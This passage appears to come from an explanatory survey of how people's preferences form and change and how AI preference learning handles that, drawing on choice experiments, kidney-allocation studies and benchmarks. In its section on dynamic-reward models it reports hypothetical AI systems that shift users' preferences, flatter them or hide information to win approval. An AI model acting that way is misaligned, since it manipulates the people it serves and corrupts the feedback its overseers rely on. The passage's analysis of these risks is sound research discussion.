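In another of their experiments, 39 students chose 12 times from sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. In 60% of the first six choices and 49% of the last six, they picked an oven that they later rated below another in the same set. Random picks would do this about 67% of the time, so the early choices were not much better than chance, and the students' preferences were still far from settled in the later ones. The students never used the ovens, so they could only have learned from making the choices.

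Both experiments compared choices with ratings people gave at the end, and the table shows that drift can produce the same pattern as learning. Steady drift within one session seems less likely than learning, but a stronger test would repeat the same choices at several points and check whether successive answers increasingly agreed.

Hoeffler and Ariely also distinguish settling a preference from acquiring a taste. A parent buying a second stroller may have worked out how much weight matters compared with price. A beer drinker often starts with sweet, light beers and comes to prefer bitter ones, so their ideal beer changes. The drinker may consistently choose sweet beers for a year before their taste shifts. Consistent choices show that a preference is stable for now, but more experience may still change it.

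### Learning a choice without learning a preference

Experience can also teach people which option to pick in one setting without teaching them what they value. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* (Shen and Liu, 2016) includes an experiment with two toothpastes, A and B. A scores 75% for whitening and 45% for fresh breath, and B scores the reverse. Adding a decoy that scores 70% for whitening and 45% for fresh breath tends to make A more popular, because A clearly beats the decoy and B doesn't. A shopper can choose A for that reason without deciding whether whitening matters more than fresh breath.

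Amir and Levav (2008), in *Choice construction versus preference construction*, found that people who learned from sets with a decoy came to use it as a cue for choosing. They learned how to choose in that one context but remained less certain how much each attribute mattered to them. When a new set included a compromise option, such as a toothpaste that scores 60% on both attributes, they were more likely to choose it.

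Shen and Liu found the opposite with 118 students and six kinds of product. Students who had first chosen from sets with a decoy later picked the compromise option 31% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had first chosen between two options and 49% for those who had made no earlier choices. Shen and Liu suggest that the decoy made people think harder about the trade-off. But the original two products reappeared in the later sets, after a break of about five minutes, so the result doesn't show that people had learned a preference they could apply to new products. A second experiment made it unlikely that memory of the earlier choices alone explained the result.

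Direct experience may weaken context effects. In *The Effect of Experience on Context-dependent Decisions*, Ert and Lejarraga found no decoy effect when people learned about gambles by trying them, even if they had also read exact descriptions. But trying a gamble teaches people how often it pays, so the finding may not carry over to cases where people need to discover their own taste.

These experiments suggest a further check on AI feedback. If an interface always shows Noor the same gentle reply and two plain refusals, one worse than the other, she may pick the better refusal every time. Repeating the same set would confirm her answer. Showing the better refusal and the gentle reply among different alternatives would reveal whether she has a preference between them. Even a preference she constructed while answering could pass this check, since *Preference construction and preference stability*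 (2008) argues that constructed preferences can be stable.

### Graders who revise their criteria

People judging AI output also work out what they want as they go. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic tests of a language model's output. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to see and grade some outputs to discover them. The paper calls the resulting changes in their criteria "criteria drift".

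Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had required every name the model extracted from a text to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

One developer twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. In a retest, those grades would have looked like evidence of a stable preference, even though the developer's opinion had changed. Instructions that reward consistency could therefore hide the changes developers want to detect.

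Criteria may not settle with more grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt that an extra hour or two would have been enough, because the criteria depended on the outputs that people happened to see. A new model would produce different outputs and might prompt new revisions. The two developers who changed "every" to "most" may have been stating more accurately what they had wanted all along, or they may have lowered their standards to match what the model could do.

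*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raised the same doubt after studying experts and ordinary users. Some of the participants' concerns became less prominent once they reviewed actual outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. Experience also may not improve judgment. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers grew more familiar with the criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate. They paid more attention to references in the second round, but tended to judge credibility by the number of sources rather than whether they were real or relevant.

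Changing standards also make it hard to tell whether an AI system has improved. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrected for this by having people rate the same control idea in two waves, alongside research ideas from an AI system. If someone's rating of the control idea rose by one point, the analysis subtracted one point from that person's second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas. A system whose ratings also rose by one point would show no improvement. This correction assumes that a person's standards shift equally for all ideas, and any noise in the control rating carries over into the corrected scores.

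### An assistant that sees only the choices

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, give a mathematical account of helping someone who is still learning what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option, based on how earlier ones turned out.
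2. The assistant decides which option to deliver, and may overrule the request.
3. The person experiences the delivered option and learns how good it was.

The assistant sees what the person requests but not the payoffs. If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally requests the wrong option, the assistant can deliver whatever they have requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the expected total loss from the assistant's mistakes then stays finite, however long the two work together. They also proved that the same rule can fail permanently with a greedy learner, who always requests the option with the best record so far.

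Suppose Noor uses an AI assistant to write refusals. She knows from long experience that short ones go well 40% of the time. Gentle ones would go well 80% of the time, but she has never tried one. She asks for a gentle refusal first, and after that for whichever style has had the higher success rate so far. The assistant follows her first five requests, then treats her preference as settled and always uses the style she requested most.

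The first gentle message has a 20% chance of going badly. If it does, the only gentle message she has tried has failed, so she asks for short ones the next four times. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to four requests for short messages and one for a gentle message scores short messages 1.4 higher, and the assistant writes only short messages from then on. If the first gentle message goes well, most of her five requests will be for gentle messages, and the assistant settles on that style, which is the better one.

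Even without an assistant, Noor might have given up on gentle messages if she always chose the kind with the best record so far. But suppose she is a little curious and asks for a gentle message every tenth time. If the assistant obeyed, the next one would have an 80% chance of going well. A success would raise her record with gentle messages to one out of two, better than the 40% she gets from short ones, and she would switch. Even if it went badly, further attempts would eventually bring her record close to 80%. Instead, the assistant treats her request as a slip and writes a short message, so she learns nothing new about gentle ones.

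Her requests now look like a firm preference. She asks for short messages nine times in ten, the fitted gap rises toward 2.2, and pairs of her requests match 82% of the time. Yet about 40 of every 100 messages go well for her, although 80 could have. Rising consistency is evidence of an informed preference only if the person has kept experiencing the alternatives.

Chan and colleagues proved that a different rule would avoid this trap. The assistant delivers every option again at increasingly long intervals, say at the 10th, 20th, 40th and 80th messages, and otherwise delivers the one requested most. This works in the long run if the person asks for the option with the best record more often than any other. Noor would receive a few gentle messages she hadn't asked for, her record for them would approach 80%, and her requests would eventually change.

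They also trained assistants on simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each option succeeded with its own unknown probability. The table shows how many more or fewer successes the same simulated person had with the assistant than alone.

| How the simulated person learns | Assistant trained on this way of learning | Assistant assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best record, with occasional random choices | +2.1 | −4.0 |
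| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Favors promising options with little record | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Plans almost optimally | −0.7 | −1.5 |

Treating the person's preference as settled did worse in every row, and in four of the five it did worse than giving no help. A wrong theory of how someone learns could also do harm. The person in the first row benefited only from an assistant trained on that person's exact way of learning.

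A person who switches after every failure learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because the assistant can tell from each request whether the last option worked. With assistance, a person using this strategy did almost as well as the best learner did alone. A real assistant could get the same information by asking Noor how the last message went, which may be more useful than asking which style she prefers.

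When the assistant could either choose an option itself or let the person choose, it learned through training to explore, observe and then exploit. It first delivered all the options about equally so that the person could learn about them, then watched what the person chose, and finally delivered its best guess. Preference data from before the exploration would be much less informative than data from after it.

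No real people took part in these experiments, and people may learn in ways that none of the five strategies describes. The model also assumes that each option has a fixed value for the person, who only has to discover it. This assumption fits Noor finding out which messages work, but not someone who comes to like bitter beer, or a user whose tastes change because of what an AI system shows them.

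### When the system changes the preference

Carroll and colleagues developed a model for these cases. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. That description consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. Their version, the **dynamic-reward Markov decision process**, has five parts:

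$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states of the world and $A$ is the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same person can score the same step differently at different times. The transition rule $T$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and state of mind, given the current ones and the system's action, so the system can change how the person will judge it.

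If one way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, there is no conflict. Otherwise, the problem is **normatively ambiguous**, and someone has to decide whose judgment counts.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob initially scores each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each at +100. Three showings total −300 by the original Bob's preferences and +300 by the final Bob's. If Bob scores each showing by his preferences at the time, the total is +100, because he dislikes only the first.

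Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a system could pursue, and found a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards any change the final person approves of |
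| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Ignores delayed harm |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on their development allowed | May leave little for the system to do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
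| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | May allow only inaction |

A system that follows a person's **initial** preferences gains nothing by making later ones easier to satisfy, so this seems the safest option. It protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest, the system will try to draw him back in. Following initial preferences can also cause people to lose them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

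A system that follows people's current preferences has an incentive to change those preferences whenever the later gains outweigh the initial displeasure. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time have nearly this objective. Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

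Following **final** preferences gives the system even more freedom, because this objective ignores earlier objections. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles it in some respects, since people judge a reply after reading it. This creates an incentive for the assistant to win their approval by flattering them or hiding information. These comparisons with existing methods depend on simplifying assumptions, and the examples are deliberately small. The examples show that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would.

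Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which accepts a way of acting only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the acceptable ways, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. In Bob's case, the only acceptable option is for the system to do nothing.

Better measurement alone would not solve the problem, because the analysis already assumes complete knowledge of every version's preferences and how they change. We also can't tell from the scores which changes are legitimate. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves, every score could stay the same, but many people would want the system to persist.

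### Which version of a person to follow

The main argument for following people's later preferences is that they often know more by then. After trying both styles, Noor can judge gentle messages better than she could after one bad experience, so an assistant that kept following her first five requests would be acting on a misjudgment. The argument is strongest when she has had time to reflect and still endorses how her preferences changed.

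*Constructive Alignment* builds on this idea. It argues that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so alignment should govern how preferences change instead of trying to satisfy them as they are. In its formal sketch, the system tries to improve a person's well-being over a whole period, within certain limits. One is **reflective endorsement**, which caps how dissatisfied the person may be at the end when they look back on the whole course of events. Another is **inner coherence**, which caps the conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. The paper also calls for limits on manipulation, and for people's beliefs to stay well grounded.

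Reflective endorsement is an unreliable test because the system may have turned the person into someone who endorses the result. The final Bob looks back with approval. Carroll and colleagues' Alice asked her assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food, but if it instead soothes her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly, she will approve too. Checking for inner coherence doesn't solve the problem either. A man who works such long hours that he neglects his family could resolve the conflict by working less or by ceasing to care about his family, and both would pass a test that measures only inner conflict.

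The test therefore relies mainly on the limit on manipulation, and setting that limit requires deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate. The result also depends on when the person looks back, since someone may endorse a change after six months and regret it after ten years. The sketch acknowledges this and mentions judging over a longer window as an alternative.

*Constructive Alignment* criticizes ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. This criticism holds for Bob, but less so when the versions of a person disagree only a little. Suppose the assistant usually writes what Noor asks for and occasionally offers a gentle draft that she can decline. Early Noor may find the drafts a slight nuisance, but she would probably rather have this assistant than none, and so would the Noor who comes to prefer gentle messages. The assistant can therefore let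 her preference develop without first deciding which version of her is right.

When the influence is stronger, it matters how the later preference came about. If Noor moved from short to gentle messages after trying both and seeing how her friends reacted, developers have good reason to follow her new preference. If the assistant had stopped showing her short messages, or kept telling her that they were unkind, her approval would be much weaker evidence. Her answers could be A, A, B, B in either case, so developers would also need a record of what the assistant showed and told her between answers.

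## Finding change inside a fitted preference model

In ordinary use, Noor may never judge the same two replies twice, so developers often can't detect change by comparing repeated answers. But if she judges 60 pairs of replies in January and 60 different pairs in March, developers can fit a separate preference model to each month and compare the models. If the January model scored short replies higher and the March model scored gentle ones higher, that would suggest her preference had changed. However, two models fitted to 60 answers each will differ somewhat even if her preference hasn't changed.

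### How the comparison works

The method suits options that researchers can describe with a few features, such as a message's length and warmth. It has four steps:

1. **Fit one model per person per session.** Each option's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k (A_k - B_k)}}$$

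Here $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the two options' values on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the person gives that feature. Fitting finds the weights that best explain the choices from one session.

2. **Let the models predict the same new comparisons.** Researchers generate thousands of random pairs and count how often two session models pick the same option.
3. **Correct the agreement for chance.** The formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa.
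4. **Compare the feature weights over time.** This step shows which priorities seem to have changed.

Raw weights can mislead because they also depend on how consistently someone answers. Mørkbak and Olsen, in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, explain that each fitted weight is the person's true weight multiplied by a scale factor, which shrinks as their answers get noisier. Suppose Noor's weights for brevity and gentleness rise from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4. Her priorities are the same, and she is only answering more consistently. Both sets of weights pick the same reply in every pair, so the predictions in step 2 agree. If her weights instead went from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1, her priorities would have changed and the predictions would differ. *Taste or Scale?* (2026) warns that researchers who compare groups of patients can also mistake a difference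 in consistency for a difference in preference.

### Session models for 404 people

Keswani and colleagues applied this method to the kind of kidney decisions Boerstler and colleagues had studied, but with many more participants. They invited people to five sessions of about 22 minutes, spaced about 45 hours apart on average. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two patients with eight listed features, such as number of children, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404.

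When people saw the same pair repeatedly, they gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two pairs in which seven of the eight features favored the same patient. The team then used the session models to predict answers to 10,000 random comparisons. Chance-corrected agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

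The team also split participants at the median by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and separately by how well their models from consecutive sessions agreed. It calculated the entropy of each person's fitted weights to see how many features they relied on. Entropy is low when one feature dominates and high when the weight is spread evenly.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | Pattern across sessions |
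|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features at first, then increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then also concentrated on the most important one |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with large shifts in their weights |

The least stable people were also the hardest to predict. The team trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. A GPT-2 model trained on everyone's pooled answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

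### Fatigue or a settled view

The two groups with stable answers simplified their decisions as the sessions went on, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have grown tired and looked only at the features they cared about most. In that case, developers should arguably trust the earlier choices, which people made after weighing all the information. Or people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later choices are the better guide.

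Both explanations predict the same choices. The data records which patient someone picked but not why, so the team considers this a fundamental limit of learning preferences from choices. It is similarly unclear why some groups gave unstable answers. Their preferences may still be forming, which would be a reason to keep asking. Or they may deliberately consider each case anew because so much is at stake, in which case developers could follow their current preferences while pointing out the contradictions.

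The team recommends asking people for their reasons, though these can be ambiguous too. At the end of the study, it asked those who had completed all five sessions how strongly each feature had influenced them. In the two groups that simplified, the ratings differed more from the fitted weights, probably because people rated several features as important while their choices depended on only a few. This mismatch could mean that they were tired and ignored features they still cared about, or that they had a settled rule and didn't realize how simple it was. The difference between groups was barely significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of rating them. Researchers who survey patients face the same question, and *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?* notes that they have no standard for how many failed consistency checks make someone's answers unusable.

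The timing of the simplification might help distinguish tiredness from a settled rule. Tiredness from a 22-minute session should wear off before the next one two days later, so tired people would use fewer features at the end of each session and more at the start of the next. People who had settled on a simpler rule would still be using it when the next session began. This test would not identify people who had become bored with the study as a whole.

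People may also have kept the same rule and made fewer slips in applying it. With only 60 answers, random errors cause the fitted model to give some weight to features that a person ignores. In a rough calculation, if someone cares about only one of the eight features and picks the patient who does better on it 78% of the time, the model gives that feature about 52% of the total weight. If practice raises their consistency to 87%, the feature's share rises to about 63%, so they seem to have simplified their rule even though it hasn't changed.

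### Models differ even when nothing has changed

Boerstler and colleagues had earlier compared session models in their two smaller kidney studies, with a fixed decision rule as a baseline. In Study Two, the rule gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer. If the two are tied, it chooses the one with more elderly dependents, and so on through the five features. The researchers applied the rule to the pairs that real participants had seen, fitted a model to each session, and measured how often the models agreed.

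| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Same fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

These figures come from random forests, which combine many decision trees, and they include chance agreement. Logistic regression, which fits weights as in the formula above, gave the same ordering.

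Models fitted to separate sessions of answers from a fixed rule disagreed on more than 11% of comparisons, because each model had only about 60 answers to learn from. Models of real people disagreed more, and Boerstler and colleagues took this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

However, the baseline rule is both constant and free of noise. Someone with constant preferences who sometimes slips, or who is torn between two similar patients, gives noisier answers, so their session models would also agree less than 88% of the time. The paper acknowledges that indifferent people can switch between patients while their strategy stays the same.

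Noise could explain the whole difference in Study Two if it made each session model 5 to 6 percentage points worse at recovering the person's true rule. This rough estimate assumes that each session model matches the rule on a share $h$ of comparisons and that different models make independent errors. Two models then agree on $h^2 + (1-h)^2$ of comparisons, so an agreement of 88.6% requires $h$ to be about 94%, and 79.6% requires about 88.5%. That much noise is plausible, but the published figures don't show whether the participants were that noisy.

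The baseline rule is also unusually easy to learn, because waiting time alone decides about three quarters of random pairs in Study Two. A person who weighs all five features against each other will face more pairs with closely matched options, so their session models might agree less often even if they never made a mistake.

The comparison between different people has a different problem. Boerstler and colleagues based it on one model per person, fitted to all of that person's sessions (up to 600 answers), while the models for single sessions had about 60. More data makes a model less noisy, so with equal amounts of data, people would probably agree with themselves more clearly than the table suggests.

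### Which kidney results point to real change

The least stable group in the larger study looks much like a group of people whose preferences are constant but whose answers are noisy. Such people would contradict themselves on repeated pairs, and their fitted weights would spread over many features and vary between sessions. They would also be hard to predict. Even with no change in preferences, a perfect model's error rate would be 16 percentage points higher for people who give their usual answer 81% of the time than for those who give it 97% of the time.

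Keswani and colleagues report that the group's weights moved further as the sessions went on (correlation 0.74). But their measure adds up the squared differences between consecutive sessions, so it can only grow, and it would grow even for someone who gave noisy answers but whose preferences never changed. The division into groups may also partly reflect attendance. The paper defines a person's model stability as a sum over consecutive sessions, so someone who completed three sessions would score lower than an equally consistent person who completed five, unless the team adjusted for this.

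Two other results are harder to explain by constant noise, which would have the same effect at every gap between sessions. Session models agreed less as the gap grew, and for the least stable group, networks trained on one session generally made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. Both trends were small. The rank correlation between gap and agreement was −0.12, so time accounts for only about 1% of the variation in agreement, and the fitted increase in errors was only a few percentage points over the rest of the study.

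Noise that grows over time could also produce these trends, for example if people paid less attention in later sessions. Researchers could check by comparing pairs of sessions that are equally far apart. If noise grew, the models from sessions 4 and 5 would agree less than those from sessions 1 and 2. If preferences drifted at a steady rate, agreement would be about the same in both pairs.

### Simulating a person who never changes

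A better baseline would be a simulated participant for each real one, with constant preferences and a realistic amount of noise. Neither kidney paper reports this check, which has four steps:

1. Fit a single model to all of a person's answers from every session.
2. Go through the pairs that the person saw and draw a random answer to each one from the model's probabilities. If the model gives patient A a 70% chance, the simulated person picks A 70% of the time.
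3. Fit a new model to each simulated session and measure agreement exactly as for the real sessions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 1,000 times. If the real agreement is lower than in 95% of the simulations, constant preferences with this amount of noise are an unlikely explanation.

The check depends on giving the simulated person the right amount of noise. A model fitted to a few hundred answers tends to exaggerate the weights, which makes the simulated person too consistent and real people seem more changeable than they are. If someone's preferences did change, the single model blends the old ones with the new, which makes the simulated person too noisy and can hide the change. The pairs that came up twice in each session can be used to adjust for both errors. People rarely change their minds for good within 22 minutes, so the simulated person should contradict themselves within a session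 about as often as the real one. The data from Keswani and colleagues are public, so other researchers could run this check.

Researchers can also avoid fitted weights by randomly reassigning a person's answers to different sessions and refitting the models. If the person's preferences didn't change, the real sessions should agree with each other about as well as the shuffled ones.

An earlier dispute over choices between gambles shows why such tests need checking. *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* (Birnbaum, 2012) reanalyzed an experiment in which 18 people each judged ten pairs of gambles 20 times. Birnbaum counted how many answers changed between every two rounds, to see whether distant rounds differed more than close ones, then shuffled each pair's answers among the rounds to see how large such a pattern would be by chance. Eight of the 18 people showed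 significant departures from independence on at least one of two tests.

Cha, Choi and colleagues, who included one of the original experimenters, then simulated thousands of data sets for *Reply* (2013) from people with constant choice probabilities, some of them matched to real participants. An accurate test would have produced evenly spread p-values, but one of Birnbaum's tests didn't, and the spread depended on the simulated person's choice probabilities. The results for his other test were less clear. Birnbaum's findings also failed to replicate on two other sets of gambles that the same people had judged. When Cha and colleagues used an older test, which counts switches between successive answers, only about 3% of 540 results were significant, no more than chance would produce. But this test used just 20 answers for each pair of gambles and examined each pair separately, so it could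 easily have missed a modest change that affected several pairs.

Chatbot replies would add another source of disagreement, because developers would fit neural networks to text instead of fitting a few weights to listed features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models whose ranking of two replies reverses after an edit that leaves the meaning intact. Two session models could therefore rank a new pair of replies differently for reasons unrelated to Noor. To capture this effect, developers would have to fit the same network to the simulated answers, using the same training procedure.

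### How many answers it takes to detect a shift

Suppose Noor picks short messages over gentle ones 70% of the time and then becomes indifferent, so that she picks them 50% of the time. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The number of answers they need before the change, and again after it, is approximately:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

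Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares before and after. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. For Noor, this gives 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 answers before and 90 after.

| Share of short messages, before and after | Answers needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 70% and 60% | 350 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. In the larger kidney study, no one saw a repeated pair more than ten times, far too few to detect a moderate shift on that pair. Even with 60 answers to one question before the shift and 60 after, a fall from 70% would have to reach about 45% to be detected reliably.

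Some tests of new methods use much larger changes. The main experiments in *PEARL* (2026), for instance, instantly invert the preferences of some simulated users. By the formula above, detecting a flip from 80% to 20% takes only about seven answers before the change and seven after.

The formula also assumes that developers know when the change might have happened. *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (Han and Lee, 2024) describes a method that estimates the number and dates of changes from the comparisons themselves. It divides the data into periods, each with its own scores, and adds a period only if the better fit justifies the extra complexity. The method located changes well in simulations. But searching many possible dates creates more chances for false alarms, so it generally requires more answers than testing a known date.

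### Pooling across features and people

The 90 answers can come from a group of similar comparisons, such as all of Noor's choices between short and gentle messages. Developers can fit one model to all her answers and add a single term for how much her weight on that trade-off changed after a given date. With eight features, this model has nine parameters to estimate, while separate models for two sessions have 16.

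This approach works only if they choose the right feature. If Noor became gentler with friends but blunter with colleagues, the two changes could cancel out and leave the term near zero.

Pooling answers across people further reduces how many each person must give. If everyone's preference shifted in the same way, 45 people could provide the 90 answers needed in each period by each judging two pairs before and two after. Pooled answers can show that a group's preferences moved on average, but not who changed. If only one person in five shifts from 70% to 50%, the group's average falls from 70% to 66%, and detecting that takes about 2,100 answers in each period. If equal numbers of people shift in opposite directions, the average may not move.

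Individual changes may therefore not show up in pooled weights. Mørkbak and Olsen describe a study in which people changed nearly half of their choices after a year, although the pooled weights did not differ significantly. In their own experiment, 25 people chose between bags of apples, with real money at stake, and chose again two weeks later. Neither the pooled weights nor the amount of noise changed significantly, but with so few people, a modest shift could easily go undetected.

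Pooled weights sometimes change. In a wind power survey led by Liebe, people repeated 59% of their choices after 11 months, and the weights differed even after the analysis allowed for changes in noise. In *Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions*, 154 older people in Flanders answered five waves of questions. The pooled weights from the first wave differed significantly from those of the next three but not from those of the fifth, which would be odd if the change were lasting.

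A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling everyone's answers and treating each person separately. It estimates the average shift and how much individual shifts vary, then pulls each person's estimate toward the average, most strongly for people who gave few answers. With 404 people, such a model might show that some preferences had changed even if no single person's answers were enough to show that theirs had. It would tend to underestimate the shift of someone who changed far more than everyone else, unless that person had answered many questions.

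## Preference change over months of using an AI assistant

The kidney studies lasted a couple of weeks, and most participants' lives probably changed little in that time. People use AI assistants for months or years, during which they change jobs, move house or fall ill. Noor may never tell her assistant that she now wants gentler messages, only that a friend has stopped speaking to her. The assistant then has to work out whether to change the style of the next message it writes, which depends on how often such events change what people want.

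### Ratings before and after a planned event

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In every survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate the same 52 everyday preferences, in areas such as food, daily routine, risk and work style. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences that it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the six preferences again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

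The team counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were underway and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13% to 22%). Lowering the threshold to one point raised the share to 69.6%, which still excludes events after which all six ratings moved.

The participants were not typical users. Of the 160, 139 (87%) worked in data annotation or AI training, and all but one were under 40. People who do this work may use rating scales more consistently than others, or they may rush through a paid survey. Participants also chose the six preferences based on what they expected the event to affect, which could have encouraged them to report a change.

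### How much of the movement is noise

The 17.5% includes ordinary answering noise, because Li and colleagues did not subtract the movement that would occur without any event. Suppose nobody's preferences changed, and each rating contained an independent random error with a standard deviation of about 1.15 points. By a rough calculation that ignores the ends of the scale, 17.5% of events would still meet the three-point definition. The table compares this noise-only case with the real data at other thresholds.

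| Smallest move that counts | Events counted in the study | Events counted if there were only noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | about 80% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | about 70% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | about 2% |

Noise of this kind would produce more small moves and fewer very large ones than the data contain. It would also spread the large moves more evenly. In events that met the three-point definition, an average of 2.6 ratings moved that far, compared with 2.2 in the noise-only case. Large moves therefore seem to cluster in particular events or people. This could be because some events really changed several preferences, or because a minority of participants answered carelessly.

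Cancelled events could provide a better baseline. Participants had chosen and rated six preferences for these too, then rated them again two weeks later even though the event had not taken place. If 12% of cancelled events also met the definition, the events themselves could explain only about 5 or 6 percentage points of the 17.5%. The comparison would be imperfect because a cancelled trip or job interview can affect people too. Li and colleagues left cancelled and delayed events out of their main estimate and did not report a rate for them. Distinguishing 17.5% from 10% would take about 330 independent events of each kind, and the study may not have enough cancelled ones.

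As another check, researchers could draw sets of six preferences unrelated to a person's event from the 52 recurring ones and count how often those sets met the same definition over the same two weeks. This would adjust for careless participants, because each person would serve as their own comparison. The paper doesn't report this check either, but the team released the ratings and the 960 reports of whether an event happened, so others could do both analyses.

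A rating taken two weeks after an event also can't show whether a real change lasted. In later surveys, participants kept rating the preferences linked to earlier events, so researchers could use the repeated ratings to separate lasting change from noise. From the third survey on, participants could explain ratings that differed from their earlier forecasts by two points or more. These explanations might identify some slips, although the choice-blindness experiment is a reason to treat them with caution.

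### Preferences about the assistant itself

The survey covered everyday life, not how an assistant should behave. *PRISM-X* (2026) has more direct evidence on that. It followed up with participants in the PRISM study about 22 months after they had described, in their own words, how they wanted an AI system to behave. Of 530 people, 488 (92%) agreed that their old answer still represented their preferences.

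This probably overestimates stability, because participants saw their old answer before judging it. It is easier to agree with a sensible paragraph labeled as one's own than to write it again. General descriptions can also stay true while particular preferences change. Noor might want "honest, helpful answers" in both years but prefer short replies in the first and gentle ones in the second.

Using an assistant may change what people want from it. In two experiments from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI system became more likely to choose AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately after the interaction, so these two experiments alone don't show a lasting change.

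### A benchmark with an outdated answer

Li and colleagues used their survey to design HorizonBench, a test of whether AI models keep up with changing preferences. It has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Language models wrote six months of conversations between each user and an assistant, averaging about 163,000 tokens per user (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

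Real conversations don't show what someone wanted at each moment, so the team used simulated ones. A program first sets what the user prefers and when that changes, and language models then write conversations to match. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences, a rate based on the survey. When an event does change preferences, the user mentions it in a short conversation without stating the new preferences. Only some later conversations express them.

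One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she likes stories and calm imagery. By December, after a restaurant fire, a heritage award and other events, the program has changed her preference to step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant to boost her confidence. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day. One of the four wrong replies describes an imagined walk to City Hall, which would have suited her in September.

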